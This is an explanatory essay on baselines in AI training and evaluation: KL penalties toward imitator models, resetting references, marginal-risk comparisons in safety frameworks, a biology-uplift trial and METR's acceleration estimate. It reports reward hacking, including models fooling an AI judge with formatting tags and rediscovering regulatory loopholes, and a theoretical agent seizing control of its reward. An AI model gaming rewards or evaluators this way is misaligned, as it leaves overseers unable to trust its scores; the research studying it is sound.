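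The reference is usually a model that predicts what people would do, not the people themselves. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this difference can make the penalty for departing from the reference unreliable. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, an imitator gives it a probability of 1%, and the trained policy takes it 1% of the time. The policy's departure from the imitator is zero, but its departure from the person is infinite. An imitator learns to give enough probability to what people do, but may also give some to things they would never do.

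Quantilizers have the same weakness. If the imitator has a 0.1% chance of taking a harmful action that the person would never take, a quantilizer with $q = 1/16$ could take it 1.6% of the time.

The problem is worst in unfamiliar situations. The argument concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable account of the person's behaviour and gives more weight to shorter ones:

1. Take any account of how the person behaves. A slightly longer program behaves in the same way until some event happens for the first time, and from then on does whatever earns nearly the highest reward.
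2. If describing this switch takes 20 extra bits, the longer program starts with about a millionth of the original's weight.
3. Until the event happens, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes their relative weight.
4. When it does happen, the imitator gives a chance of at least about one in a million that the person will start maximizing reward. A policy that does so departs from the imitator by at most about 20 bits over its whole life.

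More training data makes simple first-time events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred grows extremely slowly. So designers can't safely relax the penalty much as they collect more data.

"RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do" tests part of its argument with Mixtral, a language model that served as both the reference and a simulated student. The agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. It could depart from Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words). With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the departure came in the first few replies, because once the teacher had been silent for a while, Mixtral assigned a high probability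 to more silence.

With a limit of 10 nats, the agent can make any behaviour certain if Mixtral gives it a probability of at least 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers repeatedly ignore their students in even 1 in 22,000 real conversations. When they lengthened the conversations without raising the limit, the share of silent replies stayed the same or rose. They conclude that developers should watch the total departure from the base model, not the departure per token. The experiment shows that an agent can push a predictive model into simple, unhelpful behaviour with only a small total departure, but not that the agent would seize control of its reward, as it might in the theoretical case.

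One proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible account of the person gives it. If three plausible accounts give an action probabilities of 0, 0.02 and 0.3, the imitator gives it 0. As long as the true account is among the plausible ones, the imitator never overstates how likely the person is to take an action, so a limit on departure from the imitator also limits departure from the person. The imitator's probabilities may add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

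### Comparing states instead of actions

Even with a perfect reference, small differences in action can add up. Suppose the reference gives a patient the lower of two insulin doses half the time, and the trained policy does so 60% of the time. The departure is only 0.03 bits per decision. After 1,000 decisions, the patient has had about 600 low doses instead of 500, which is more than six standard deviations above the reference's average. The total departure of 29 bits is enough to detect the change, but it would be just as large if the choice were between two identical insulin pumps.

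*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares how often two policies visit each state and take each action there, because policies with similar actions can lead to very different states. In the paper's diabetes simulator, a policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy took similar actions, but the patient's glucose was typically far outside the healthy range.

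They also replace relative entropy with the χ² divergence,

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}\right] - 1,$$

where $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, with less weight on later times. This averages the probability ratio itself, not its logarithm, so making a very rare event common increases it much more. In the heavy-tailed example above, the χ² divergence is about 100 for both policies, while relative entropy almost vanishes for the second. With even heavier tails, though, χ² would shrink too.

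Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the reward in use, the proxy, has a correlation of $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions the reference visits. If $\Delta$ is the improvement over the reference, in standard deviations of each reward, they prove that

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac1r\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

For example, if the correlation is 0.8, the proxy improves by 2.4 and χ² is 9, the true reward must improve by at least 0.75. If χ² is 25, the formula guarantees only that the true reward won't fall by more than 0.75. The guarantee doesn't apply to a policy that visits states the reference never reaches.

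The table gives the median true reward in three simulators, where higher is better. The traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Penalty on actions, relative entropy | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Penalty on states and actions, relative entropy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 |
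| Penalty on states and actions, χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |

Comparing states made the most difference in the diabetes simulator, where decisions have cumulative effects. Laidlaw and colleagues report each method's results at its best penalty strength, which they chose using the true reward. A designer who doesn't know that reward couldn't do this. Comparing states also requires training another network to tell the two policies apart.

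The two comparisons are the same for a chatbot that gives a single answer, because the answer leads to no further states. They differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition of a proxy.

### References that move during training

Some developers periodically replace the reference with the latest version of the model they are training, which resets the penalty to zero. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best policy after $i$ such rounds is the same as under a single penalty for diverging from the original model, with the penalty's coefficient reduced from $\beta$ to $\beta/i$.

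Suppose the original model exploits a flaw in the reward once in 1,000 answers. An answer that exploits the flaw earns a reward of 1, any other answer earns 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The table shows what happens if training finds the best policy in each round and the developer then resets the reference.

| Round | Answers that exploit the flaw | Departure from the latest reference | Departure from the original model |
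|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.01 bits | 0.01 bits |
| 2 | 5% | 0.08 bits | 0.22 bits |
| 3 | 29% | 0.42 bits | 2.0 bits |
| 4 | 75% | 0.66 bits | 6.7 bits |
| 5 | 96% | 0.23 bits | 9.3 bits |

A developer who measures only against the latest reference never finds a departure above 0.66 bits, and the departure falls in the last round. Even the sum of the five departures is only 1.4 bits. Stepwise inaction baselines hide earlier effects in the same way. A developer who keeps a copy of the original model can still report the total departure from it after resetting the reference used in the training penalty.

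There are good reasons to reset the reference. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that during long training the penalty can come to dominate the objective, so the model stops improving. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that training with a fixed reference can also make the best answer extremely rare while the average reward keeps rising. In their example, the original model gives that answer at least one time in six, but once training has made it rare, recovering it takes a very long time. A penalty weak enough to allow near-perfect performance is too weak to prevent this. Resets allow a strong penalty in every round, so the model moves in small steps but can still end up far from where it started. Whether moving that far is an advantage or a danger depends on whether the reward is right.

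### Keeping, resetting or dropping the penalty

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading language models were trained with a penalty for moving away from a predictive model. Practice has since become more varied, at least among developers of open models, who publish more about their methods. Ackermann and colleagues report that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty for tasks where a fixed rule checks the answer, while the Kimi team kept it to make training more stable. Huang and colleagues list DeepSeek's training among the methods that use resets.

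The case for dropping the penalty is strongest when the reward is hard to exploit. Ackermann and colleagues trained small Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics, with either a rule or another language model judging the answers. The table shows how many test questions the models answered correctly.

| Training | 0.5B model, rule | 1.5B model, rule | 0.5B model, AI judge | 1.5B model, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
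| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the AI judge and no penalty, the larger model almost stopped solving the problems. Models trained without a penalty had learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and formatting tags. The penalty prevented most of this, but gradient regularization, which has no reference policy, worked better in all four cases. It steers training away from solutions where a small change in the model would change the reward sharply, because the reward is often wrong there.

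Resets had mixed results. On a summarization task with a one-billion-parameter model, a stronger reward model scored the trained model's summaries above the human-written ones 78% of the time with resets and 62% with a fixed reference. Resets also helped two of the other three models, but made almost no difference to the third. On a test of general instructions, they did about as well as a fixed reference for two models and worse for the largest. Weakening the fixed penalty didn't match the summarization results, even though in theory it leads to the same best policy as resets. The results therefore depend on how training proceeds as well as on the reference.

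Other experiments found that the penalty did little to stop reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a Llama model trained against an AI judge learned to exploit it to a similar degree at every penalty weight from 0 to 0.1. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained models to score well under simulated regulations with known loopholes left open. In three high-stakes cases, models without a defence rediscovered 70% of the loopholes on average, and a penalty for leaving the reference changed this only marginally.

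*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) helps explain why the results differ. When a flawed checker accepts both correct answers and exploits, the penalty pulls the model towards the original model's mix of the two. That is useful if training would otherwise lead to more exploits. In one experiment, training without the penalty would have reduced them, and a strong penalty lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%.

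## Comparison points in evaluations of deployed AI systems

Evaluators of deployed AI systems can't rerun the world from a saved state, so they have to compare outcomes under the system with something they can observe, such as outcomes for a group of people who don't have it or the trend before deployment.

### A control group without language models

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs) help beginners do laboratory work that could also help someone make a dangerous virus. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety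 classifiers switched off. The other 76, the control group, could use search engines, Wikipedia and YouTube, and read discussion forums but not post in them. The researchers blocked the control group from using any LLM tools they knew of, including AI summaries in search results.

Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) and five in the control group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. Cell culture was the core task completed most often, by 68.8% of the LLM group and 55.3% of the control group, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that LLMs multiply the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because so few people finished the core tasks, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

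The trial's results measure the effect of having LLMs compared with having none. In 2025, a beginner outside the laboratory could already use several LLMs. If one company had withdrawn its models, people could have switched to another company's, so any single company's models may have had a much smaller effect than all of them together.

Suppose a newer model raises the success rate in cell culture to 80%. That is 25 percentage points above the trial's control group, but only 11 points above the group with mid-2025 LLMs. The smaller difference is more relevant to deciding whether to release the new model, and the larger one to measuring how much LLMs have changed what beginners can do.

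A comparison with people who had only textbooks would probably show a larger effect, but part of that effect would come from the internet, which both groups used. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM.

Forecasts would have made a much worse baseline than the control group. Experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the control group and 27% of the LLM group would complete the core tasks. Without a control group, someone who compared the LLM group's actual 5.2% with the predicted 12% would have concluded that LLMs more than halved the success rate, when in fact the tasks were harder than the forecasters expected.

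### A past trend

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares the company's recent progress with its earlier progress, because no control group exists for a whole company.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR measured the rate of improvement using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Taking other evidence into account, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October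 2025.

METR's other analyses of the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

A past trend is a good baseline for AI's contribution only if progress would have continued at the same rate without AI. METR guesses that AI is responsible for only about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would have been 1.2. Progress is then about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI, rather than twice as fast. AI's total contribution could be larger if it was already helping before October 2025.

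nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread, offers another explanation in a comment on METR's report. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's progress showed a similar change only in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, and Anthropic's acceleration may be a delayed version of OpenAI's, which happened before coding agents were good enough to explain it. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but thinks AI explains most of the acceleration now. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check which explanation fits it better.

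The shape of the trend also matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could suggest a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with no other change in the rate of progress. Unreleased models rule out that reading. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits quite well.

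| Baseline for Anthropic's recent pace | Ratio | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Its own pace from March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 | METR's estimate |
| Trend that includes all developers' models | 1.4 | METR's estimate |
| Its earlier pace, with the Mythos jump treated separately | 1.63 | Another fit to METR's graph |
| Its present pace without AI's help | About 1.7 | Calculated from METR's rough guesses |

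The baseline could also change. The recent trend in METR's graph is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If progress continues at 29 points a year and next year's evaluators use the previous year as the baseline, they will find no acceleration, although the models will still be improving nearly twice as fast as they did before October 2025.

Anthropic's policy threshold for acceleration compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that progress meets the threshold when the company observes or expects it to be twice that rate and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The baseline rate may differ from the average rate over METR's nineteen months,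 and because the threshold is exactly 2, the choice between them can determine whether progress meets it.

The choice of quantity also matters, as in the cube factory example. Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace of progress without faster growth in computing power requires software to improve two to three times as fast. In a simple model where researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally, the required speedup in researchers' work is the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times. Because new ideas also become harder to find, Cotra guesses that the figure is about ten. A company could therefore describe the same change as a doubling of overall pace or a tenfold increase in the speed of researchers' work, using the same baseline period.

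### Other available systems

A model's marginal risk is the danger it adds to what is already available. This is usually easier to estimate than the total danger, because evaluators can compare two systems without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists possible baselines, including human performance, the models available in some past year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model.

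*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download, with other available systems. A developer can do little about a model once people have downloaded it, so OpenAI gave more weight than in previous releases to how much the model would add to existing technology. The comparison included three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), closed models and, where possible, human experts.

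*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well. The best models came within five points of human experts' estimated score.

On this test, gpt-oss added little compared with other open models, but it could add much more for people who have no expert to consult, since its answers are not far below expert level. That is an inference from the scores, and it calls for caution because good test scores did not lead to many more completed experiments in Hong and colleagues' trial. The closed model is a poor baseline because its developer can monitor users and withdraw access, so equal scores don't imply equal danger.

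*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that most evaluations still don't make such comparisons systematically. It recommends the strictest testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, standard testing for those that match them, and lighter measures for those well below. Under this rule, a model that would have needed the strictest testing last year could need only light measures this year, even if its capabilities haven't changed, because closed models have improved.

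### What the safety frameworks compare with

Most large developers publish a safety framework, which describes the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will use if they find them. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with a framework in October 2025 considered risk relative to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. The table lists the comparisons in the texts that Williams and colleagues quote.

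| Developer | Date of text | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | February 2025 | Public research or existing tools, "such as internet search" |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Available tools and information, including "currently available open-weights models" |
| Meta | February 2025 | Whether the harm "would not occur without this particular model" |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | A rival's dangerous model without "comparable safeguards" |
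| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | For security, similar public models with weaker protection |

Some of this wording is changing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own models would then add little risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, lists commitments related to competitors in a separate appendix. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's regular risk reports now assess both overall and marginal risk.

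None of the comparisons in the table includes a date. "Existing tools" meant something different in February 2025 from what it means in December 2026, so the baseline can change even if the wording stays the same. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a model with a world without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, or with the most dangerous models already available.

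According to Williams and colleagues, the security commitment (Commitment 6) in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to allow comparisons with open models. They find it less clear whether a company may make the same comparison for the safety measures in Commitment 5.

### Many small steps

Suppose the yearly chance of a serious AI-assisted attack was 1% in 2023, and each new model raises it by 10% of its current level. Suppose also that a developer may release any model that raises the chance by less than 15% of the baseline.

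| Release | Yearly chance of an attack | Increase over the previous release | Increase over 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.21% | 10% | 21% |
| 5 | 1.61% | 10% | 61% |
| 10 | 2.59% | 10% | 159% |

All ten releases pass when compared with the moving baseline, but the second fails when compared with the 2023 baseline. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. The moving baseline hides the total change, as resetting the reference policy does during training.

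A moving baseline can become stricter over time. European transport regulators use the principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the best existing ones, so the required level of safety rises as transport gets safer. The marginal-risk baseline for AI, by contrast, becomes less strict, because each dangerous model makes the next one look more acceptable.

Developers can reply that a fixed baseline counts risk from earlier releases against their new models. Suppose an eleventh company offers a model no more dangerous than the tenth release. The chance of an attack is 159% higher than in 2023, but stopping the eleventh company wouldn't lower it. OpenAI similarly argues that safeguards can do less to reduce the overall risk once another company has released a dangerous model without them.

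This reply assumes that attackers know about the other dangerous model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt these assumptions. Even if they hold, the reply applies only to deliberate misuse. If a chatbot sometimes gives harmful medical advice, a second chatbot with the same flaw can harm additional people. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

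Measuring each company's impact against a baseline where the other companies act as they did can also leave a harm attributed to none of them. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the same disease. Each mine's owner can correctly say that the worker would have become ill anyway. The five marginal effects are all zero, although the worker would have stayed healthy if all five owners had taken precautions. Some courts hold each owner liable in such cases, just as many people would hold a thief responsible for stealing golf clubs that someone else was about to take.

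*Marginal risk is BS* objects that companies should be coordinating to avoid unacceptable risks instead of treating one another's models as given. It also argues that, because there are only three to ten frontier developers, a single developer's share of the risk should still be a tenth to a third of the total, and a share that large is probably alarming if the total is.

OpenAI tries to limit this decline by promising to keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's, and to lower them only after confirming the rival's position and announcing the change. That prevents OpenAI from matching the weakest company exactly, but if a rival cut its safeguards sharply, OpenAI could still make a large reduction in its own. Confirming the rival's position is also hard. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and in 2025 Anthropic couldn't say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed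 a capability threshold.

The developers' reply is strongest when a company is deciding about one model that actually duplicates another. It is not a reason for a regulator to stop tracking the total since 2023, because no individual company's decision depends on that total.

### Records that would expose a convenient choice

The simplest safeguard is to date the baseline. If a company names the tools and models it used for comparison and the day it chose them, readers can tell whether marginal risk fell because the company's model is safer or because competing models are more dangerous. Chen's insurance contract fixes its safe default in advance for a similar reason.

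Earlier versions of a framework are also useful comparison points. Williams and colleagues found that OpenAI added a clause about competitors between its 2023 and 2025 texts. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but its 2024 version also allowed them if any rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Pre-registration makes it harder to choose a comparison after seeing the results. Hong and colleagues registered their trial before participants started, and their analysis plan before the analysts knew who had used LLMs. They also disclosed later changes. For example, after the trial but before learning who was in which group, they lowered the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original.

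The registration shows that the researchers had chosen the core tasks, where the LLM group did slightly worse, as their main outcome. Without these records, a reader couldn't tell which result they had meant to emphasize. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the LLM group and 62.5% of the control group succeeded at cell culture, a statistically significant difference. A company selling a laboratory assistant might prefer to cite that result, while one defending a model's safety might prefer to cite the core tasks.

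Publishing results against several baselines shows readers how much the results depend on the choice of baseline. METR did this for its index, giving a range of 1.1 to 2.9. It also published the graph, so dprkay could fit another trend. Readers can't do a similar check with the redacted evidence, although METR listed what it had seen and could not discuss.

An outside reviewer can sometimes reveal a difference that the public record omits. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic considered a higher true figure plausible but thought its estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the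 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.
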